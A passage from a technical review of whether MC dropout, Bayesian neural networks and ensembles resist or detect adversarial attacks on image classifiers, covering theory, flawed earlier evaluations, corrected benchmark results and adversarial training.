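But having an opposite for every network doesn't guarantee that the slopes balance. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) calls the earlier cancellation result a conjecture and proves it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie on a flat subspace. Such a network is a Gaussian process, and its average prediction depends on a new input only through that input's length and its dot products with the training inputs. A tiny step at right angles to the subspace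 doesn't change the dot products or, to first order, the length, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction.

The 2020 theorem is also poorly stated, because it concerns the gradient of the loss. A smooth loss that can't be negative is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient is zero there even for a single network. The later result, about the gradient of the prediction, is the informative one.

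This leaves several gaps for finite networks:

- Only the average slope vanishes. With 50 sampled networks in the example above, the average of the sampled slopes still has a standard deviation of 0.14.
- A single-step attack may use only the gradient's sign. As Carbone and colleagues acknowledge, a minute gradient can still point the attack in a useful direction.
- A slope of zero at one point doesn't make the function flat nearby. The function t² has no slope at t = 0 but equals 1 at t = 1.
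- The theory requires the true posterior, and Carbone and colleagues know of no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the limit.

Bortolussi and colleagues measured the slope at right angles to the data in a two-dimensional problem. For networks with 512 hidden units sampled by HMC, the slope averaged between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the assumed noise, which was smaller than the 0.123 for an ordinary network but not zero. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accept the limiting theory but found that finite Bayesian networks, even ones sampled by HMC, were highly vulnerable in practice.

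A more basic problem with dropout is that its masks can't reverse a slope. In the example, training leaves the slope a at some fixed value, and masks with a drop rate of 0.5 multiply it by 0 or 2. The average slope is still a, so the attack works. Weight decay may shrink a to zero, which protects the prediction, but then the masks agree everywhere off the line and can't flag inputs there.

### Confident mistakes have low disagreement

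Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, because the average entropy subtracted to obtain it is never negative. Smith and Gal pointed out what this means for attacks. An attack raises the averaged probability of a wrong class, which eventually lowers the predictive entropy and with it the highest possible mutual information. For two classes, the limits are:

| Averaged probability of the wrong class | Highest possible mutual information (bits) |
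|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

A detector that rejects inputs with more than 0.1 bits of mutual information therefore can't reject any input whose averaged probability for one class is above 0.987.

Consider an attack on a network with two masks, where each row gives the probabilities of the wrong class at one stage:

| Stage | Mask A | Mask B | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
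|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| On the boundary | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.278 |
| Label changed | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.77 | 0.141 |
| Attack continued | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

Disagreement rises as the attack crosses the decision boundary, then falls below its starting value. In this example, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes would be easy to detect, while one that continues would produce an image that looks safer than the original. A detector tested only against weak attacks can therefore seem much better than it is.

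Gal and Smith's proof uses the same inequality in the other direction. If the sampled networks disagree strongly at an input, their average can't be confident there. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out detection. Detection depends on whether the attacker can find an input within the allowed distance on which the sampled networks make the same mistake. Dropout's subnetworks share their weights, and training rewards them for agreeing, so such inputs should be easier to find than with independently trained networks.

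### Attacking the uncertainty measure

The attack in the table lowers mutual information only as a side effect. An attacker who knows the detector can target the measure directly and maximise

loss on the correct label − c × mutual information

where c sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. Mutual information is a smooth function of the sampled probabilities, so the attacker can average over many masks and compute its gradient just as for the loss. The extra term does make the task harder, because one small change to the input now has to achieve two things.

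*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) uses the term "over-confidence attacks" for attacks that lower uncertainty, and credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first study of attacks on an uncertainty measure. In preliminary classification experiments, *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that such attacks easily manipulated all the measures tested. MC dropout tended to be the most robust and deep ensembles the least, although the shared weights in MC dropout would suggest the opposite.

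An attacker can also raise the uncertainty of ordinary inputs until the detector rejects them, which makes it useless. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested attacks that raise or lower uncertainty on a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST by variational inference. Raising the predictive entropy of digits was easy, and after large changes entropy could barely be used to separate digits from unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy of the unfamiliar images also worked, but was harder and took stronger changes.

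## Does dropout-based uncertainty hold up against adversarial inputs?

Dropout-based uncertainty fails against deliberate attacks. It usually rises under random noise and weak attacks, which made early results look promising. But under a standard iterative attack, a dropout network's uncertainty tends to be lower on the images that fool it than on ordinary images, even when the attack isn't designed to avoid detection. Several studies that reported better results for dropout or other Bayesian networks had errors in their code.

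### Early results on small images

In 2017 Li and Gal attacked dropout networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on MNIST, and averaged each prediction over ten dropout masks. A single-step attack reduced these networks' accuracy less than an ordinary network's. The ordinary network was confident in its wrong labels, while the dropout networks' predictive entropy kept rising as the changes to the images grew.

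Li and Gal then used an iterative attack to turn other digits into zeros. After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain, and the images they confidently labelled as zeros had started to look like zeros. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to redraw parts of a digit, so some of these images hardly count as adversarial. Li and Gal called the results initial and wrote that much more research was needed.

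In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman and colleagues built a detector that used logistic regression to combine two measurements. One was the variance of the predictions across 50 dropout masks. The other was how densely training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the network's last hidden layer. The detector had to separate adversarial images from clean ones and from images with a similar amount of random noise.

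Feinman and colleagues evaluated the detector by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random non-adversarial image. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the detector reached 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on SVHN and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. They trained the logistic regression on examples from the same four attacks that they tested it on, although they described the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm".

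Their results for the dropout variance alone contain a warning. The table gives the share of images whose variance rose under attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 92% | 75% |
| Iterative, stopped once the label changed | 99% | 83% |
| Iterative, continued past that point | 61% | 4% |

When the attack continued, uncertainty rose for only 4% of the CIFAR-10 images, as one would expect if the attack pushes the network towards the same wrong answer under every dropout mask. The combined detector still scored 0.95 on these images, probably because the density measurement fell for 99% of them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the dropout detector was the hardest of ten to defeat, but adversarial inputs designed to evade it fooled it 98% of the time.

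Later that year, *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested MC dropout and three other approximate Bayesian methods on MNIST with a single-step attack. Accuracy dropped quickly, but predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled networks that disagreed with the majority all rose.

Random noise raised the same measures in much the same way. Rawat and colleagues inferred that the networks treat adversarial images as far from the training data. The similarity also means that a detector based on these measures couldn't distinguish an attack from harmless noise. MC dropout also gave confident predictions for one kind of meaningless image, with all pixels drawn from a bell curve fitted to the training set. Rawat and colleagues called for testing MC dropout against stronger attacks.

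### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal tested this in March 2018. They first studied digits and suggested that attacks exploit "holes" in dropout's uncertainty far from the training data, which would explain why dropout networks remain vulnerable.

Many defences that work on MNIST fail on other images, so they also used photographs of cats and dogs. They took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. Each prediction was the average of the network's outputs under 20 dropout masks. As in the test by Feinman and colleagues, the detector had to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones. The table gives the results for pixel changes of up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

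| Attack | AUC: mutual information | AUC: predictive entropy | Labels changed, masks on | Labels changed, masks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 0.56 | 0.43 | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 0.73 | 0.07 | 90% | 76% |
| Momentum iterative | 0.66 | 0.05 | 92% | 74% |

Mutual information gave a modest signal against iterative attacks and almost none against the single-step attack. Doubling the size of the changes to the images made little difference. Predictive entropy did much worse than guessing, because adversarial images nearly always had *lower* entropy than the others. A detector that flagged the most confident predictions would have scored at least 0.93 against the iterative attacks. Smith and Gal thought many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network.

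They wrote that they "do not claim that dropout alone provides a very convincing defence". They did say that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own results for cats and dogs, every attack at both sizes changed more labels with the masks on than off. The masks also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, possibly because of the high drop rate.

### What a fair attack on a random model looks like

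Because MC dropout's prediction is an average over masks, a fair test averages the probabilities first and measures the loss afterwards:

loss of the average = −log[(1/T) Σₜ Pₜ]

where Pₜ is the probability that mask t gives to the correct class. Some studies measured each mask's loss first and then averaged the losses:

average loss = (1/T) Σₜ (−log Pₜ)

This changes which masks influence the attack most. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability P of 0.9 under one mask and 0.01 under another, so the average is 0.455. The slope of −log P with respect to the logit has size 1−P, which is 0.1 for the first mask and 0.99 for the second.

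With the average loss, 91% of the total slope comes from the second mask, which is already wrong. Reducing the probability it assigns to the right answer from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower the average prediction by less than 0.005. Rawat and colleagues showed that with the loss of the average, the slope for each mask is also multiplied by its share of the total probability. The first mask then supplies 90% of the slope, so the attack works mainly on the mask that still supports the right answer.

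An attack that targets the average loss is therefore usually weaker, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Feng and colleagues recommend several other checks for tests of Bayesian networks:

- Keep dropout on, but fix any layers that would otherwise adjust themselves to the test images.
- Watch for gradients that vanish, which can mean that a numerical problem is blocking the attack.
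- Increase the allowed change. A large enough change should defeat any model, so accuracy that stays high suggests a faulty attack.
- If the model still seems robust, attack an ordinary network that uses the same weights, or a few fixed samples from the model.
- Test a detector with attacks that target its uncertainty measure as well as the label.

They also argue that a detector deserves as much scrutiny as a robust classifier, because Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that a good enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier, though the conversion would take an impractical amount of computation. Researchers haven't solved robust classification despite many years of work, so a claim of easy detection should raise suspicion.

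### Errors in earlier studies

Feng and colleagues examined the four earlier studies they knew of that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks, had public code and had not already been refuted. All four applied the softmax function twice when computing the attack. Standard attack software takes logits as input and converts them into probabilities, but a Bayesian network usually outputs probabilities already. With two classes, a second softmax turns (0.99, 0.01) into (0.73, 0.27). The loss then hardly depends on how confident the network is, which weakens the attack.

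The cats-and-dogs experiment had two more errors. One involved batch normalisation, which rescales units' outputs. It uses the mean and spread of the current batch of images in training, but should use fixed values in testing. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed clean, noisy and adversarial images separately, so the batch statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to.

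The other error was that the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the pixels spanned a range of about 255. This erased most of the content and made the images look very similar, so their mutual information was very low. The detector was supposed to accept noisy images, so the error raised its score.

After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, the detector was no better than random rejection, even against an attack with only ten steps. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. A stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

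Studies by Carbone and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks stay accurate under attack. Their code averaged the gradients of separate losses. The logits were also so large that numerical overflow turned many gradients into zeros, leaving the attack no direction to follow. The table compares the reported accuracy on MNIST with the corrected values.

| Inference method | Clean images | Single-step: reported | Single-step: corrected | Iterative: reported | Iterative: corrected |
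|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Independent Gaussian on each weight | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The reported numbers already looked suspicious, because the iterative attack did slightly less damage than the single-step one.

The fourth study, by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, added a training penalty to make a Bayesian network more robust. Its attack used the gradient of one randomly drawn network instead of the gradient of the average prediction, and its step size was thousands of times larger than the total change allowed. With changes limited to 0.16 per pixel, correcting these errors lowered MNIST accuracy from 44% to 24% under the single-step attack and from 11% to 4% under the iterative attack.

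### Accuracy under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used four inference methods: MC dropout, HMC, an independent Gaussian on each weight, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that approximates the distribution over functions instead of weights. The dropout networks had a drop rate of 0.1 after every activation function.

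The main attack took 40 steps and used 10 sampled networks at each step, while the final prediction averaged the outputs of 100 sampled networks. No pixel could change by more than 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which are the usual limits in robustness research. The table shows robust accuracy for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

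| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| MC dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | – |
| Independent Gaussians | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, MC dropout was right 94% of the time and the ordinary network 93%. Under attack, both did worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. None of the Bayesian methods had a meaningful advantage on any dataset.

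On CIFAR-10, function-space inference kept 44% accuracy against the single-step attack, compared with 24% for the ordinary network and 26% for MC dropout. The iterative attack eliminated this advantage.

Feng and colleagues also tried smaller limits on the attacker's changes for the two variational methods other than dropout, and again found no clear advantage over ordinary networks. This test is relevant to the objection that the original limits were too generous to the attacker and that Bayesian averaging might help against smaller changes. Results at the smaller limits varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, so a single favourable comparison there would mean little.

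HMC's failure shows that dropout's crude approximation isn't the only problem for the Bayesian argument. But the evidence covers only a network with about 100,000 parameters, so nobody knows whether near-exact inference would protect larger networks.

### Detection under attack

A network that misclassifies adversarial images could still be useful if its uncertainty were higher on them. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and rejected those with the highest predictive entropy. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images, called selective accuracy, over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

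Suppose the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong. Random rejection then gives an average of 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the adversarial images first. Once it has rejected a share r of all the images, accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1−r), which reaches 100% at r = 0.5. The average over all rejection rates is about 85%. A detector that rejects all the clean images first averages about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give these limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line.)

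| Mixed with clean images | Dropout, MNIST | Dropout, FashionMNIST | Dropout, CIFAR-10 | HMC, MNIST | HMC, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with random noise | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Single-step attack on the label | 83% | 75% | 77% | 87% | 76% |
| Iterative attack on the label | 25% | 32% | 23% | 63% | 48% |
| Iterative attack on the label, then on uncertainty | 27% | 29% | 20% | 60% | 41% |

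Dropout's uncertainty worked quite well against the single-step attack, which fits the early results on MNIST. Against the iterative attack, it was much worse than random rejection because the network was more certain about adversarial images than about clean ones. Filtering out uncertain images would have removed mostly clean ones.

The attack in the third row targeted only the label, so the detector fails even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. Targeting the uncertainty as well lowered dropout's score by three points on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and slightly raised it on MNIST. It had a larger effect on function-space inference on MNIST, lowering the score from 39% to 18%.

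HMC did better than dropout. On MNIST it stayed above 50% even against the combined attack, so its uncertainty was still somewhat useful for detecting attacks. This is limited evidence that a better posterior helps detect more attacks. On FashionMNIST, though, HMC also did worse than random rejection.

The detector for the cats-and-dogs network also failed once the code was correct, even though that network had a drop rate of 0.5. The low noise from a drop rate of 0.1 therefore may not fully explain dropout's results. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) later used the combined attack as a test, alongside attacks on accuracy alone and on predictive entropy alone.

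### Attacks on unfamiliar images

Bayesian networks are more often used to recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Feng and colleagues were the first to attack them in this role. They mixed familiar images with an equal number of unfamiliar ones, such as clothing for a network trained on digits, and counted every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. The attack slightly changed the unfamiliar images to lower their predictive entropy. The table gives the average selective accuracy before and after the attack.

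| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Dropout: before | Dropout: after | HMC: before | HMC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 84% | 20% | 84% | 47% |
| Clothing and digits | 77% | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 78% | 15% | – | – |

Before the attack, dropout separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. After the attack on the house numbers, its score was about as low as possible, meaning it rejected nearly all the familiar photographs before any of the unfamiliar ones. HMC again held up better than dropout but did slightly worse than random rejection. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacks on a mix of digits and letters also sharply reduced selective accuracy at every rejection rate.

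### Noise, corruption and attack

Good performance on noisy or damaged images is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. In the detection test, the noise had a standard deviation equal to the attack's per-pixel limit, so the two kinds of change were similar in size. Dropout networks classified nearly all the noisy images correctly but misclassified nearly all the attacked ones.

A simple linear score shows why. The score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights all have size w but random signs. An attack can lower the score by nwε by shifting every pixel value by ε in the right direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of ε raises the score through some pixels and lowers it through others, so the effects mostly cancel and the typical change is only √n × wε. The attack is therefore √n times as effective as noise, which is 28 times for the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit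 and about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Natural corruption, such as blur or fog, has more structure than random noise and can do a lot of damage, but nobody has chosen it to fool a particular network, so different dropout masks can still give different predictions. This helps explain why dropout improved calibration on corrupted photographs in the benchmarks by Ovadia and colleagues and by Zamyatin and colleagues. An attack removes that advantage because it uses the network's gradients to find a change that misleads most of the masks at once.

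### Favourable results since 2021

Some studies still report that Bayesian methods help. According to Feng and colleagues, Uchendu, Campoy and co-workers found in 2021 that a form of variational inference other than dropout made two standard image networks slightly more robust than their ordinary versions. Uchendu's group released no code, so Feng and colleagues couldn't check the attack for the errors they had found elsewhere. Arno Blaas's doctoral thesis, from the same year, compared HMC with ordinary networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

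Three studies from 2025 report that MC dropout's uncertainty rises under attack. In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), it rose sharply when standard single-step and iterative attacks altered photographs of faces. The study calls the rise a reliable signal for flagging unusual inputs. However, the attacks it lists target the label, not the uncertainty, and higher average uncertainty doesn't show how many adversarial images a threshold would catch or how many clean ones it would reject.

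Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained ResNet-50 to recognise landmines and other unexploded weapons in simulated images. They used a drop rate of 0.1 before the last layer and 100 masks per prediction. For a single image of a grenade, the variance was 0.22 before any attack, 0.28 to 0.56 under single-step attacks, and 2.5 and 5.6 under iterative ones. A noisy image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.84, so a threshold low enough to catch the single-step attacks would have rejected it too.

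The large values under iterative attack seem to conflict with the results of Feng and colleagues, probably because the two studies measured different things. A probability can't have a variance above 0.25, so values of 2.5 and 5.6 must come from the logits. With dropout only before the last layer, doubling that layer's inputs roughly doubles the logits and quadruples their variance. An attack that makes the network very confident can therefore raise this variance even if the network predicts the same wrong class under every dropout mask.

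Unusually large logits might still help expose an attacker who ignores them. Lekhak and colleagues didn't try an attack that also kept the variance low, and they acknowledge that their approach may not work against every attack.

In the third study, *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025), Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues trained a network to predict which parts of a vehicle's surroundings are visible to its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Their simulated attacker added up to 150 false points to the sensor data. A dropout network trained only on clean data predicted poorly under this attack, but in example maps its predictions also varied much more across dropout masks. They proposed raising an alarm wherever this variation exceeds a threshold, but gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

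In those maps, the false points were scattered evenly across the scene without using the network's gradients, so they are closer to an unusual sensor fault than to the attacks that defeated dropout on images. Hallyburton and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could get past simple filters for false points, but they didn't test such an attacker against their dropout alarm. The network that stayed accurate under attack had trained on attacked data, so its resistance came from that training and not from dropout.

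## Do other ensembles resist attack better than dropout?

Ensembles of separately trained networks resist attack barely better than dropout, unless they are trained on adversarial examples. Near-exact Bayesian sampling failed under attack too, so dropout's crude approximation can't fully explain its failure. Averaging removes only the errors on which members differ, so an attacker can search for errors they share.

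### Shared weaknesses

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another network trained on the same data. This transferability allows black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the target's weights and attacks a substitute network instead. *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports one such test on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. An ordinary ensemble of three networks correctly classified 15% of the images made on substitute networks.

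*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on Ilyas and co-workers' explanation that image datasets contain *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people and change under tiny alterations of the image. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn similar non-robust features. This would explain why ensemble members can disagree about unfamiliar images and still fail together under attack. An attack deliberately adds a pattern that pushes every member towards the same class, and unfamiliar images usually contain no such pattern.

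Even members with nothing in common give limited protection if there are only a few of them. Suppose the loss gradients of M members all have length g, and the average cosine between pairs of them is c (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The average gradient then has length

g × √[(1 + (M−1)c)/M]

The damage from a small change limited by the L2 norm is roughly proportional to this length. In Wu and colleagues' ordinary ensemble of three, c was about 0.2 for a typical CIFAR-10 image, which gives a length of 0.68g. Perpendicular gradients would reduce this only to 0.58g, and an attacker would then need changes about 1.7 times as large as those needed against a single network.

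The measured gains from plain ensembles are small. Wu and colleagues' ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 95.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under an iterative attack, its accuracy fell to 7.5% with pixel changes of up to 0.02 and to 0.4% with changes of up to 0.04. At the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), which lies between these two, the dropout network tested by Feng and colleagues had 4.2% accuracy.

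Adding more networks to an ensemble isn't enough to make it robust. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attacked an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks with changes of up to 6/255. A different way of combining the predictions had 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging, so ordinary averaging can't have been more than 6% accurate under attack. They also pointed out that averaging logits lets one network override the rest. If nine networks favour the right class over a wrong one by 2, and an attacker makes the tenth favour that wrong class by 30, the average favours the wrong class by 1.2.

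### Training members to have different weaknesses

Several methods try to make ensemble members fail on different inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which rewards members for agreeing on the right class while spreading their remaining probability over different wrong classes. Pang and co-workers reported that adversarial examples transferred much less between members trained this way. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead trained members to have loss gradients that point in different directions, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019).

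Yang and colleagues argued that neither kind of diversity matches the weaknesses that attacks exploit. Their method, DVERGE, targets those weaknesses directly. For example, it slightly alters a photograph of a dog until a hidden layer of one member responds to it as it does to a photograph of a cat. The other members then train to label the altered image "dog", so they learn not to rely on the same features. Yang and colleagues reported that this nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between members. They aimed DVERGE mainly at black-box attacks, and added adversarial training to defend against attackers who can see the weights.

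Wu and colleagues used dropout to make the networks in an ensemble differ. They trained three networks together and applied dropout to the last hidden layer of each. Every network has its own preferred range of activation strength. Dropout keeps units near that range with a probability of up to 0.98 and units far from it with a probability of about 0.13, which pushes the networks towards different features. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the weights.

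| Attack (largest pixel change) | Plain ensemble | ADP | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Single-step (0.04) | 34.3% | 43.3% | 65.6% |
| Iterative (0.02) | 7.5% | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Iterative (0.04) | 0.4% | 15.3% | 27.5% |

Weak tests may explain much of these gains. The loss gradients in Wu and colleagues' ensemble were typically about two million times smaller than in the plain ensemble. Such tiny gradients are a typical sign of *gradient masking*, where the gradient doesn't point towards nearby adversarial examples even though they exist. Wu and colleagues took them as a sign that the model is smooth. But if the gradient described the loss near an image, changing every pixel by 0.04 would raise the loss by less than a millionth, and the iterative attack made the ensemble wrong on most images. Wu and colleagues also computed guaranteed bounds, which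 favoured their method over the plain ensemble, but only for much smaller networks and changes of up to 0.0005.

They didn't use AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), combining four attacks that need no user tuning. They tested more than 50 published models and found that robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, often by more than ten points.

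ADP has lost much of its apparent advantage. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) found it less robust than previously thought when an attack ran for more iterations, and another attack in Wu and colleagues' comparison left it with 0.8% accuracy. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that tests using even the leading attacks of the time considerably overestimated the robustness of ensemble defences. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) concluded that most ensemble-based approaches remain vulnerable to *adaptive attacks*, which are attacks designed for the particular defence. It reported better results for ensembles whose members each learn a different part of a code that identifies the class.

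### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more ambitious defence in August 2024. Their network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It also makes a prediction from each of many intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction often affects earlier layers less. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions and limits the influence of any one.

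"Ensemble everything everywhere" reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, it reported about 78% and 51%, which would have been records.

Later that year, a re-evaluation reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. This result was also wrong. In December 2024, Stanislav Fort found that the attack code let changes to the image accumulate across rounds, up to 20 times the allowed limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported that when the limit was enforced, a stronger version of the model had a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

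The corrected re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found most of the claimed robustness to be illusory. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, close to the original claims for that code, but their adaptive attacks reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. They attributed the difference to gradient masking caused by the random noise and the CrossMax rule. When they modified the model so that every image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, the original test found one for only 60% of the images.

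Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images per dataset, and they didn't test the adversarially trained version, whose code wasn't public. Fort also objected that some successful attacks fool people too. At a lecture, audience members choosing from a short list of classes mostly picked the same labels as the model, "road" for an altered image of a house and "mountain" for an altered image of the sea. Zhang and colleagues found some changes of this kind, but others that didn't resemble anything in particular.

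### Adversarial training

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training itself. For each batch, the program attacks the current network to find changes within the limit that raise the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In symbols, it looks for weights w that minimise

average over examples of [max over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ, y; w)]

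where x is an image and y its correct label. According to Yang and colleagues, this makes a network prefer robust features to non-robust ones.

Adversarial training became the reference standard because it kept working as attacks improved. Zhang and colleagues write that every other kind of defence supported only by experiments has eventually been broken. They list two alternatives with guarantees. Certification computes a lower bound on a network's robustness. Randomised smoothing trains a network on noisy images, then combines its predictions for many noisy copies of each new image, perhaps a thousand. This gives a probabilistic guarantee. Averaging over random noise can therefore protect a network, but nobody has shown that random dropout masks offer a similar guarantee. Adversarial training also helps against black-box attacks. In *RobustBlack* (2024), a simple version cut the success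 rate of the strongest such attack from 79% to 16%.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard test is 75.28%, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. This figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyses 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The leading model is a large adversarially trained network that classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% after replacing the last layer of another adversarially trained model, but it uses a special test because standard attacks don't work properly on the new layer.

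Adversarial training is expensive. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture:

| Dataset (largest pixel change) | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
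|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture, so the losses are approximate. With exact matches only, the loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

### Combining it with ensembles

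An ensemble can recover some of the accuracy on clean images that robust models lose. MixedNUTS combines one robust and one ordinary classifier. It has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at the 8/255 limit, 4.3 points below the best ordinary network's 99.5%.

An ensemble of adversarially trained networks can also be somewhat more robust than any one of them. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) describes an ensemble of four such networks that reached 48.7% robust accuracy, against 43.9% for its best member. The other three members scored between 24% and 39%, so part of the benefit was not having to know in advance which network would be best.

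Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, compared several diversity methods after adding adversarial training to each. Their own method, CEAT, gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree. All the ensembles consisted of three small ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Qureshi | 79.6% | 34.7% |
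| ADP | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| CEAT | 85.7% | 51.8% |

CEAT's handling of disagreement may account for less than half of its lead. Li and colleagues also trained an ensemble on attacks against its average prediction, without any diversity term. Under a 20-step attack, it kept 56.4% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for the best earlier diversity method they tested and 59.3% for CEAT. A fourth member added only 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

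Wu and colleagues also combined their dropout method with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 15.7% to 27.5% under an iterative attack with changes of up to 0.04. They again didn't use AutoAttack, so the doubts about gradient masking still apply.

### Training the uncertainty itself

Adversarial training can also target the uncertainty estimate instead of the label. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) did this with ensembles of five dropout networks, to detect unfamiliar images rather than attacks on the label. They drew ten masks per network and used the mutual information computed from all 50 predictions to flag unfamiliar images.

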